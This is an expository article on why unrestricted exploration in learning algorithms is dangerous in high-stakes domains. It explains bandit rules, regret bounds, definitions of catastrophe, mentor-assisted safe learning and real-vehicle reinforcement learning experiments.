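# Why unrestricted exploration of actions is dangerous in driving, medicine and finance

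## What exploration is and why learning algorithms try every action

In statistics and machine learning, exploration means taking an action to learn what it does, rather than because it currently looks best. Much of the theory of automated decision-making depends on it. A program that places advertisements can show each one to some visitors and count the clicks to find the most popular, and the visitors who see the dull ones lose nothing important. In driving, medicine and finance, a trial can kill a person, unsettle a patient or break the law, and some researchers argue that this kind of exploration should not be used there. Judging that argument requires knowing what the standard methods do and why their designers made them try every action.

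### Actions, policies and rewards

An action is an option the decision-maker can choose at a given moment, such as braking, giving a dose of a drug or approving a loan. A reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out, and a loss is a negative reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The learner doesn't know the rewards at first and has to find a good policy from experience.

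The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions and sees only the outcome of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and actions are usually called "arms" in this literature. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. The problem itself came from medicine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace it to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who had clinical trials in mind. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, also considered choosing among a handful of untested treatments for a long sequence of patients a "more worthy setting" than gambling.

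The problem is hard because a learning algorithm gets feedback only on the action it takes. A doctor who prescribes drug A never finds out how the same patient would have done on drug B, so knowledge of B has to come from patients who receive it. Weather forecasting is easier in this respect, because the forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was.

In driving and intensive care, an action affects the situation the learner faces next, which it does not do in a bandit problem. Researchers therefore model these tasks as Markov decision processes, which add a state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples. The learner observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. An action with a poor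 immediate reward can be the right one because of the states it leads to. Exploration is also harder, because the learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and a bad trial may leave it in a state it would never have chosen.

### Why picking the best record so far fails

A learner that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with the "greedy" policy using three actions that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it happens to try the worst action first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so it picks the worst action again. Further data pull the estimate towards the true 0.7,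 which is still above 0.5, so the learner keeps choosing that action and learns nothing about the two better ones. For this reason, the greedy learner did not always settle on the best action when Russo and colleagues simulated ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each.

So the learner must sometimes take an action that does not look best. The three standard rules differ in how they choose when to do this, and a second example from the same tutorial helps compare them. A learner has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and action 3 only five times with 2 successes. Action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1. Action 3 is probably worse too, but five trials are too few to be sure.

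### Three rules for exploring

Epsilon-greedy is the crudest of the three. Each round, the learner takes the action with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε (say 0.9). With probability ε (here 0.1), it picks an action at random, with equal chances for all. In the example, the random picks give actions 2 and 3 a thirtieth of the rounds each, although there is almost nothing left to learn about action 2. As Russo and colleagues point out, epsilon-greedy never rules out an action. A random pick can land on an untried action, and later picks will keep returning to it for as long as the program runs, however bad the results.

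Upper confidence bound rules replace chance with optimism. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the best-known version, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. For each action the learner computes

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the number of rounds played and s the number of those rounds in which it took this action. It then takes the action with the highest total. The square root is a margin of error, wide enough that the true average very probably lies below the total. In the example the totals come to about 0.72 for action 1, 0.52 for action 2 and 2.14 for action 3, so the learner takes action 3. If that action kept succeeding at a rate of 0.4, the learner would stay with it for roughly 140 rounds before the margin had shrunk enough for action 1 to win again. Under this rule ignorance counts in an action's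 favour. An action with no trials at all would have an infinite margin, which is why UCB1 opens by taking every action once, before it compares anything. The rule that Lai and Robbins devised in 1985 opens in the same way.

Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 paper, works with beliefs. For each action the learner keeps a probability curve over the possible success rates. For success-or-failure rewards this is a beta distribution with two counters, α and β, which both start at 1. Each round has the same steps:

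1. Draw one plausible success rate for each action from its curve.
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that action's α after a success, or to its β after a failure.

The learner therefore takes each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the record. In the example, Russo and colleagues calculate these probabilities as 0.82 for action 1, practically zero for action 2 and 0.18 for action 3. This is much less wasteful than epsilon-greedy. But an action with no record still has the flat starting curve, on which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the alternative is a well-tested action with a success rate of 0.9, the learner will try the unknown action in about one round in ten until results come in.

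The rules get steadily better at avoiding actions already known to be poor, but none of them lets the learner reject an action as too dangerous to try even once.

### Regret

Researchers compare such rules by their regret, the total reward lost by comparison with the best policy the learner could have followed. In a bandit problem the best policy is to take the best action every time. If that action has average reward μ\*, and an action a has average reward μ(a), then over T rounds

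regret = Σ (μ\* − μ(a)) × (expected number of times the learner takes a)

with the sum running over all the actions. Each inferior action adds its shortfall multiplied by how often the learner took it. A learner does well in this sense if regret grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks to nothing.

With a fixed ε, epsilon-greedy's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Take two actions with success rates 0.9 and 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. In a million rounds, the random draws alone pick the worse action about 50,000 times, which loses about 20,000 successes. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current round. This method requires a lower limit on the gap between the best action and the next best to be set in advance, and in their experiments performance fell off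 quickly when the setting was wrong. UCB1 doesn't require that limit. Their theorem puts the expected trials of an inferior action with shortfall Δ at no more than 8 ln T / Δ² plus a constant of about 4. In this example, that is at most about 695 trials in a million rounds. Thompson sampling has a guarantee of much the same order, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi.

Regret is a sum of losses, so different sets of losses can produce the same regret. Steier calls it an average-case measure, suited to long runs in which occasional mistakes are tolerable, and gives clinical trials and autonomous vehicles as examples where it is unsuitable.

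### The least a learner can get away with

A cleverer rule might be expected to do without the trials of inferior actions altogether. Lai and Robbins proved that none can, provided it has to work wherever someone puts it. Their condition is that regret must grow more slowly than any power of T, however small, for every possible combination of success rates. Any rule that meets it must try each inferior action b, in the long run, at least about

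ln T / KL(p, p\*)

times in T rounds, where p is the success rate of b and p\* that of the best action. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for success-or-failure rewards is

KL(p, p\*) = p ln(p / p\*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p\*))

It measures how much evidence an average trial of b yields against the idea that b is as good as the best action.

The proof compares two cases that are identical except that b is inferior in the first and slightly better than every other action in the second. The learner has to do well in both, and only trials of b can tell them apart. Results typical of the first case can also occur in the second by bad luck, but after m trials of b the probability of this falls to roughly e^(−m·KL). A learner that wrongly gives up on b in the second case loses a little in nearly all of the T rounds, so the probability of that mistake must be no more than around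 1/T. Setting e^(−m·KL) equal to 1/T gives m = ln T / KL.

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and a million rounds, ln T is 13.8 and the divergence is 0.51. Dividing the first by the second gives about 27 trials of the worse action. The theorem concerns the limit of very long runs, so 27 is a benchmark and not an exact minimum. If a failure is an ignored advertisement, this is a very good result, because the learner reliably finds the better action and loses only about 11 clicks in a million rounds.

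If each failure is a crash, half of the 27 trials end in one. That is about 13 or 14 crashes, when the better action would have produced about 3. The regret is still 11, and by the usual measure no learner can do better.

The failure rates in this example are unrealistically high for driving, since even the better action fails one time in ten. More realistic rates raise the number of trials but hardly change the number of extra crashes. Suppose the better manoeuvre ends in a crash once in 10,000 attempts and the worse one once in 1,000. The divergence drops to about 0.0014, which makes the two much harder to tell apart and raises the benchmark to about 9,800 trials of the worse manoeuvre. Those trials produce about ten crashes, where the better manoeuvre would have produced one.

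A rule that always takes action A has no regret wherever A is best, but it does terribly everywhere else, so Lai and Robbins exclude it through the condition in their theorem. Their bound therefore applies to learners who must be ready for any world, including one in which the frightening action is the right one. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, a 2026 paper, restates a more general version due to Burnetas and Katehakis, in which the learner knows a class of possible reward distributions for each action. If no distribution in that class would make the action best, the divergence counts as infinite and the logarithmic minimum falls to zero. A learner who already knows that an action cannot be worth taking therefore has no need to sample it, but must still sample actions it knows too little about to rule out.

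### What makes the trials harmless in theory

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of low regret "essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors". This is reasonable if the learner can recover from every error, and nearly all of the theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that it can. Plaut and colleagues call an error a catastrophe if no later good performance can make up for it. The standard assumptions exclude catastrophes from the model in several ways.

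Researchers usually assume that losses in bandit problems are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, one trial can lose at most 1, and UCB1's opening round over K actions can lose at most K, which is negligible over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that bounding the average reward of each action is enough. The assumption gives less protection than it seems to, because the scale is arbitrary. An engineer can score a crash as minus one million and then rescale all the rewards to fit between 0 and 1. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but a single trial can still lose a million of the original units.

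When actions change the situation, a limit on each round's loss no longer limits the total harm an action can do, because one bad action can worsen every later round. Theorists then usually make one of two further assumptions. One is that the task comes in episodes, each of which starts afresh whatever happened in the one before, as in a video game or a driving simulator. The other is that the learner can reach every state from every other state, so a mistake does no more harm than the losses on the way back. Neither assumption holds on a real road, where a crash can kill a passenger.

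Plaut and colleagues also describe a less obvious way of assuming the problem away, which is to change how regret is measured. Some analyses compare the learner only with the best anyone could do from its current state, and ignore the better states it might have reached. After a crash that leaves a car unable to move, all actions are equally good, so by this measure the car's regret from then on is zero.

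## The argument that a single unsafe action is enough

The argument against unrestricted exploration needs only one bad trial. It has four premises:

1. Some of the actions open to the learner cause irreparable harm.
2. The learner cannot tell in advance which ones.
3. Unrestricted exploration sooner or later takes every action.
4. Nothing the learner gains later makes up for the harm.

If all four are true, a learner that explores without restriction will eventually do irreparable harm. But they are not all true in every field. The argument fails at the first step for advertising, because no single advertisement does much damage. In the essay *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano argues that average performance is the right measure when the stakes of each action are small. A system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but it adapts with retraining and does little harm in total.

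### Costly, rare, irreversible and catastrophic harm

Researchers define catastrophe differently. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) includes any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a discriminatory prison sentence. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) does not require the harm to be irreparable. It defines a catastrophe as an event that people will not accept "even a single time", such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The learner must also have made a terrible decision on observations that its designers could expect it to handle, so a car crushed by a falling crane would not count.

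A large loss is catastrophic when whoever suffers it cannot recover. Suppose a trading program loses 50 million dollars in an afternoon. A bank with 5 billion in capital can earn the money back, but a fund with 40 million goes out of business and can make no more trades to recover the loss.

A rare harm can be trivial or fatal, and the difficult cases are the fatal ones. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 50,000. A doctor who prescribes it once will almost certainly not kill the patient, but a health service that prescribes it a million times will kill about 20 people. Doctors may still be right to use it if the untreated illness kills one patient in a hundred. Almost every action has some chance of killing someone, so the first premise is trivially true unless somebody states a limit. An action is unsafe if its harm, or chance of harm, exceeds that limit in the situation at hand.

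*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot crossing thin ice. The robot can fall through in one step but cannot climb out. A planner that measures distance the same way in both directions cannot represent this. It would treat climbing out as one step too, so a fall would add at most one step to the journey. The paper therefore uses a distance that can be short in one direction and very long in the other.

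Many irreversible acts are not catastrophes. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg does the patient severe and permanent harm, but is right to do it if the patient would otherwise die. The broad definition of catastrophe, any irreparable harm, seems to include this operation. In their later work, Plaut and colleagues refer instead to irreparable errors, which excludes the operation because the surgeon had no better option. This definition is more useful for judging a learner.

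In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write about the destruction of the learner itself, which could mean that all its later rewards are zero or that its actions no longer affect anything. But when a car kills a pedestrian, the driving program usually keeps driving the rest of the fleet, where it collects more reward and can kill again. Theory that treats a catastrophe as the end of the run therefore fits this case less well.

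### Why a low average is not enough

The usual standard allows regret to grow like the square root of the number of rounds, T. If each catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and nothing else counts, a learner with that regret may cause 1,000 catastrophes in a million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round. In 100 million rounds it may cause 10,000, an average of 0.0001. As T grows, the average approaches zero even though the total number of catastrophes rises without limit.

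Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the sum of payoffs with a product. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of getting through the whole run, and the calculation does not require the rounds to be independent. If the chance of catastrophe is p in every round, the probability of surviving n rounds is

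(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 10,000, the average payoff is 0.9999 however long the run lasts. The probability of survival changes a great deal:

| Rounds | Average payoff per round | Probability of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.005% |

To have a 99% chance of surviving a million rounds, the learner would need p to be about one in 100 million.

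A learner should get safer with experience, so assuming a constant p is too pessimistic. But its risk has to fall quickly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round. If the learner could continue after each catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth possible under Lai and Robbins's result. Yet the probability of surviving N rounds is exactly 1/N, or one in a million after a million rounds. If the chance of catastrophe falls as 1/t² instead, the learner has about an even chance of surviving forever.

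Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for total regret to shrink to zero as the run gets longer, whereas the standard criterion lets it grow. They define regret as the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's, where the mentor is a supervisor the learner can ask what to do. This definition uses products instead of the usual sums, but that change matters less than the stricter limit on the total. They prove that if the mentor does at least as well as the learner in every round, the gap between the two products is never larger than the gap between the two sums, so a learner whose ordinary, additive regret shrank to zero would also be safe.

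The product is also limited, because it doesn't account for anything after the first catastrophe or distinguish between catastrophes, so a fleet operator would still need to count deaths after the first.

### Whether exploration takes every action

The third premise is plainly true for the simplest rules, which try every action quickly. An epsilon-greedy learner with ten actions and ε = 0.1 has at least a 1% chance of taking each action in any round. After 460 rounds, it has at least a 99% chance of having taken any given action. UCB1 takes every action in its opening rounds.

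Some dangers require a sequence of actions, and a learner that picks at random is unlikely to complete a long one. With ten actions to choose from, the chance that five random picks produce one particular sequence is one in 100,000. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that more sophisticated methods follow a single exploratory plan for a long time, and that a bad plan carried out consistently could do more harm than random actions.

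Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of the premise. They consider learners that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any world a computer program could generate, their results eventually approach the best attainable from wherever they then stand. This is a modest aim, since even a learner stuck in a trap can meet it. Cohen and colleagues show that such a learner must nevertheless try every course of action again and again, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The proof is by contradiction:

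1. Suppose the learner tries some course of action seven times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the eighth attempt, and from then on gives the maximum reward for ever.
3. The learner never makes the eighth attempt, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world it passes up permanent bliss at every opportunity, so its results never approach the best attainable. It is not asymptotically optimal after all.

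If a course of action destroys the learner with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. So the learner is eventually destroyed, unless it first loses all recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that real-world rewards do not stay near the maximum for ever, because a learner already receiving such rewards would have no reason to try anything else.

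One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough up. It bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal learner would have to jump.

The theorem sets no deadline, so the fatal trial could come this year or in a billion years. It also applies only to learners that do not rule out any computable world. A Bayesian learner, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the learner starts with a 50% belief that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, because its expected value is at least 0.5875. If the learner tries it in round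 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date never comes rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the learner stops trying.

The third premise therefore holds for learners with guarantees for every possible world and for the standard bandit rules, but not for all learners. It doesn't apply to the Bayesian learner, which gives up the guarantee. Whether that learner also avoids the first lethal trial depends on its prior beliefs.

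### What a learner cannot find out safely

Most of the impossibility results come from the second premise, that the learner cannot identify the dangerous actions in advance. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this premise with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to know which is which.

No learner can do well here, whatever its algorithm or computing power. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, and consider two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The worlds look identical before the first move, so the learner picks the left-hand action with the same probability in both. In at least one of them, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of going to Hell, and its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2.

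*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) has a milder version in which the learner can start again after each failure. In each episode it chooses among N actions. Only one is valid and earns the full reward of H over the episode, and any other ends the episode with no reward. A failure rules out the action that failed but gives no information about the rest, so with 100 actions even a learner that never repeats a mistake fails 49.5 times on average. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm loses reward of at least H/4 times the number of episodes or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. If the first failure were permanent, a learner with 100 actions would have a 99% chance of failing for good on its first attempt.

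A safe option changes the problem but does not always solve it. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, the learner sees an input each round and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The policy is known to do well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. When the learner abstains, it does not find out what reward it would have received by committing.

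Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a learner that always commits in the first round, regardless of the input. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, where distance measures how unfamiliar the input is, the expected regret of that one commitment is at least L × (average distance) − 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. The result also covers a learner that commits with some fixed probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits regardless of the input.

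The theorem depends on the average distance being infinite. This requires a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which extreme inputs are rare but not rare enough to keep the average finite. Suppose the chance of a distance greater than z is 1/z, for z of 1 or more. Half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2, but distances from 1 to 10 add 2.3 to the average, distances from 10 to 100 add another 2.3, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. Any single run still has a finite loss. If the average distance were 5, with L equal to 1, the expected loss from the first commitment would be less than 5. No road or hospital produces infinite losses, so the theorem should not be taken as a forecast. It does identify a real fault in the standard rules, which explore without checking how unfamiliar the situation is.

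Theorem 4.2 shows that caution stops helping when every input is far from anything familiar. Suppose a run lasts T rounds, every input lies at distance T from anything familiar, and committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − LT. If L is 1 and T is 1,000, the reward for committing is 1 in the good world and −999 in the bad one. A learner that never commits loses 1,000 in the good world and nothing in the bad one, an average of 500. A learner that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad world, so it averages at least 499.5. Either way, the regret is at least about half a point per round and does not shrink with time. The set-up is artificial because longer runs have stranger inputs, but it is a reasonable picture of a learner placed in surroundings that have nothing in common with its training.

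Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the obvious remedy, asking a mentor for help, is not enough in general if the learner asks only rarely. In their Theorem 4.1, the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty, and the learner may ask any number of questions that grows more slowly than T, the number of time steps. In the worst case, the learner's regret still goes to 1 as T grows, so catastrophe becomes nearly certain. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and tosses a coin to decide which of two actions is correct in each. The learner therefore cannot use an answer about one section to choose in another, and in sections it has not asked about, it guesses wrong half the time.

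The proof uses more sections than the learner can ask about, but fewer than there are rounds. In the model, similar inputs have similar dangers, so a mistake in a very narrow section can do only a little harm. With as many sections as rounds, a learner that was wrong every time could still survive with a fair probability. With fewer, wider sections, the small risks add up. Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. With 100,000 sections, its probability of survival is about a third. It falls to about 2% with a million questions in a billion rounds, and to about four in a million with 100 million questions in a trillion rounds.

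This is a worst case, in which the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that when there is a pattern, a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient through a form of limited exploration.

### Putting a price on harm

One objection to this argument is that safety needs no special theory because ordinary regret minimisation already covers it. If we assign each catastrophe a finite loss large enough that a single one would dominate the total regret, then a learner with low regret must have avoided catastrophes.

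The objection is right that no harm should be given infinite weight. A policy that gave death infinite weight would forbid an ambulance from driving to hospital, because every journey has some chance of killing someone. People who drive or prescribe drugs accept small risks for ordinary benefits, and any usable policy has to do the same.

But assigning a finite loss to failure does not make the standard algorithms safe. The minimum number of trials that Lai and Robbins derived depends on how often each action fails, not on how much harm a failure does, so a larger loss multiplies the regret without reducing exploration.

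With a large penalty for crashes, the guarantee also takes a very long time to become useful. Suppose a good round earns 1 point and a crash loses a million. After one crash at the start, the average loss per round takes ten million rounds to fall to 0.1. The learner still meets the guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't help anyone who cares about the first ten thousand journeys.

The designer also has to choose how heavily to penalize a failure, and can do so without noticing. Chowdhury and colleagues compare a direct route of 10 steps across the ice with a detour of 20. The robot has a 50% chance of falling through, which counts as using all 50 steps of the episode. The direct route therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. The length of the episode acts as a setting for risk, although they say that their method needs no separate one. With 50 steps,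 the robot should cross whenever the chance of falling is below one in four. With 10,000 steps, it should cross only when the chance is below about one in a thousand, even though the fall itself is the same.

The argument can meet this objection with a weaker fourth premise, that nothing the learner gains *in the time available* makes up for the harm. The premise also has a moral version, which putting a monetary value on a death does not answer. The passengers who later benefit from better driving are not the person who died, so their gains do not compensate that person.

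### Dangers that nobody needs to try

Amodei and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer. Many dangers can be recognized in the same way, without a trial. For example, a designer already knows that steering into oncoming traffic is deadly. The Heaven or Hell problem assumes that the learner knows nothing at all, so it doesn't describe most roads and hospitals well.

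A learner can also discover some dangers from records without anyone labelling them. Chowdhury and colleagues train their measure of distance on recorded episodes, pushing randomly chosen pairs of moments apart while keeping consecutive moments close together. No recorded robot ever climbs out of the ice, so nothing in the training limits the estimated time for getting out, and it grows large. Their planner had the highest average success rate across nine simulated tasks.

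The knowledge still has to come from experience, and the records contain falls only because simulated robots fell. If the records show no return journey, that may be only because nobody attempted one, and the method would then wrongly classify an untried route as impossible.

A learner can also miss a danger that is in its data by averaging it with safe outcomes. Many planning programs learn to predict the next situation by minimising the squared error, which leads them to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. When the plan is to cross ice, that mean is somewhere between crossing safely and falling through. It matches neither outcome, so the planner's predictions never include the fall. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the "mean trap" and avoid it by sampling several separate futures for each plan.

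Christiano proposes using human judgement before the learner acts at all. A reviewer looks at imagined sequences of observations and actions and marks the catastrophic ones. The learner trains on these with a reward of −1, and the process repeats until a search finds no more catastrophic sequences. This works if the search is unlimited and some policy exists that is never catastrophic, whatever happens. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so a real system would have to replace the full search with an adversary program that looks for failures. Christiano expects serious problems with that and does not think it can work on its own.

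With foresight, then, the second premise is true only for unfamiliar dangers. The argument still holds, because an exploring learner is designed to favor the actions it knows least about.

### Forbidding the worst actions

If designers know which actions are dangerous, they can forbid them. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a built-in rule that overrides the learned policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They say this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubt it would work for a program running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there are far more ways to fail.

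A designer can forbid dangerous actions, but exploration is then no longer unrestricted, so the argument still holds. Forbidding them is also difficult in practice, because few actions are dangerous in every situation. Braking hard is right when a child runs into the road but wrong when a lorry is close behind on ice. The designer therefore has to forbid combinations of actions and situations. Five actions and twenty yes-or-no facts about the road already make more than five million combinations, too many to check one by one, so the designer needs a general rule for recognising danger. If the rule misses a dangerous combination, an exploring learner can still try it.

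## Crashes and learning to drive

A car can do irreversible harm in a fraction of a second, and a driving program makes several decisions every second. Even if it rarely explores, it soon takes many random actions.

### How often an exploring car would crash

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and takes a random action 1% of the time, as epsilon-greedy would with ε = 0.01. Suppose also that one random action in 10,000 causes a crash. These numbers are only illustrative. The car would make 36,000 decisions an hour, 360 of them random, and would crash about once every 28 hours on average.

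TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles in a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the exploring car would crash about every 830 miles, or 1,200 times per million miles, which is roughly 300 times the human rate. To match human drivers, it would have to cut its random actions from 360 an hour to about 1.2 and make no mistakes in its other decisions.

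The result depends heavily on the assumed risk per action. One in 10,000 may be too high for a single random action, because the car travels only 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second at that speed and can correct itself at the next decision. At one in a million, the car would have 12 crashes per million miles, three times the human rate. But the car learns very little from an action it corrects at once. To find out whether a late lane change works, it has to complete one, which is much riskier.

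### Why a crash penalty is hard to learn from

Designers can try to make a learner avoid crashes by giving each crash a large negative reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show that this becomes harder as crashes become rarer, because the penalty has to grow to have any influence, and a larger penalty makes the learning signal noisier.

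In their example, a learner practises a manoeuvre such as overtaking. Each attempt earns a total reward R between −1 and 1, unless it ends in an accident, which earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average reward by p × r. Suppose a reckless style earns 0.1 more per attempt than a cautious one but causes an accident once in a million attempts. With a penalty of 1,000, accidents lower the reckless style's average reward by only 0.001, so the learner prefers it. The penalty has to exceed 100,000 before the learner prefers the cautious style. In general, p × r must be at least comparable with the ordinary rewards, which are around 1, so r must be at least of order 1/p.

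The variance of R measures how much the reward scatters around its average. A lower limit on it follows in three steps:

1. The variance equals the average of R² minus the square of the average of R.
2. Accidents alone add pr² to the average of R², and the average of R is no larger than pr + 1 in size. The variance is therefore at least pr² − (pr + 1)².
3. With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is 4, so the variance is at least 1/p − 4.

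If the designers want at most one accident per billion attempts, the penalty must be at least about a billion, and the variance of the reward is then about a billion too. The standard deviation is about 32,000, even though ordinary rewards stay between −1 and 1. The learner would need about 100 billion attempts to estimate a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

Smaller samples are misleading as well as noisy. A million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including an accident, so bold driving nearly always looks risk-free. When an accident does occur, it lowers the sample's average by 1,000, which outweighs everything else in the sample.

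The learner also needs a billion attempts, on average, to see one accident. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use for their experiment, an attempt covers about 400 metres and takes 25 seconds, so a billion attempts would cover about 250 million miles and take nearly 800 years of continuous driving. Subtracting a reference value from each reward is a standard way to reduce noise, but they point out that the reference value would be just as hard to estimate.

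The calculation assumes that the learner finds out about danger only from accidents. Near misses are much more common, and a penalty for passing too close to another car gives a usable signal long before anyone is hurt. To set such a penalty, the designers have to know in advance what tends to precede an accident.

### Learning on a real car

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. In this method, a neural network learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera, had to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network started with random settings, and the program added random changes to the steering and speed so that the car would explore.

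A safety driver sat in the car throughout. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the driver took control, which ended the attempt, and then put the car back in the middle of the road. The reward was the distance travelled before the driver took control. An attempt also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

A policy that steered at random needed a takeover every 7.35 metres, and one that drove straight ahead needed one every 22.7 metres. The learner drove the whole road without help after 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total. A version that learned from raw camera images, without first compressing them, took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and still needed one takeover in its test.

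Random exploration did no harm here because the team had made mistakes reversible. The safety driver could take over and reset the car, giving it the fresh starts that the standard theory assumes. If other drivers wanted to use the road, the team could end the attempt and delete it from training. The low speed also gave the safety driver time to act. A car at 10 km/h travels less than 3 metres in a second, but at 100 km/h it travels 28 metres, so a driver who needs a second to react would be too late to correct many mistakes. Less predictable steering covered more situations but was harder for the driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to limit how erratic the exploration was.

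They expected the method to weaken as the car improved, because a car that drives better needs fewer takeovers and so has less to learn from. This is a milder form of the rare-event problem.

Later work on real vehicles makes fuller use of the supervisor. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an uncrewed ground vehicle without any designed reward. A human could override the program at any moment. Each time the human did so, the program gave the human's action a value of 1 and its own rejected action a value of −1, then spread these values to the situations leading up to the takeover. The human took over often early in training and less often as the program came to drive more like the human, until the vehicle could drive by itself. The program learned which actions were bad from a person who already knew, usually before they did damage. The method requires constant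 human attention, which Li, Wang and colleagues regard as an obstacle to using such methods on a large scale.

### Copying drivers and checking plans

Developers can avoid most exploration on the road by starting from recordings of human driving. In imitation learning, the program learns to predict what the human did in each recorded situation and then does the same, so it never has to try an action to see what happens.

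Imitating human drivers also has limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people do not always react to the same situation in the same way, so the program cannot match them exactly, and its small errors can build up into large ones. A car that drifts slightly to the left reaches positions that good drivers seldom occupy, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

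Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use imitation only as a starting point, and they divide the policy into two parts. The learned part chooses "desires", their term for a target speed, a position in the lane and, for each nearby car, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A planner, which does not learn, turns these into a path. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. If the learned part chooses to push into a gap that is too small, the planner must find another path. The learner can therefore explore driving styles without directly controlling the steering wheel, and training no longer needs a penalty of a billion to discourage crashes.

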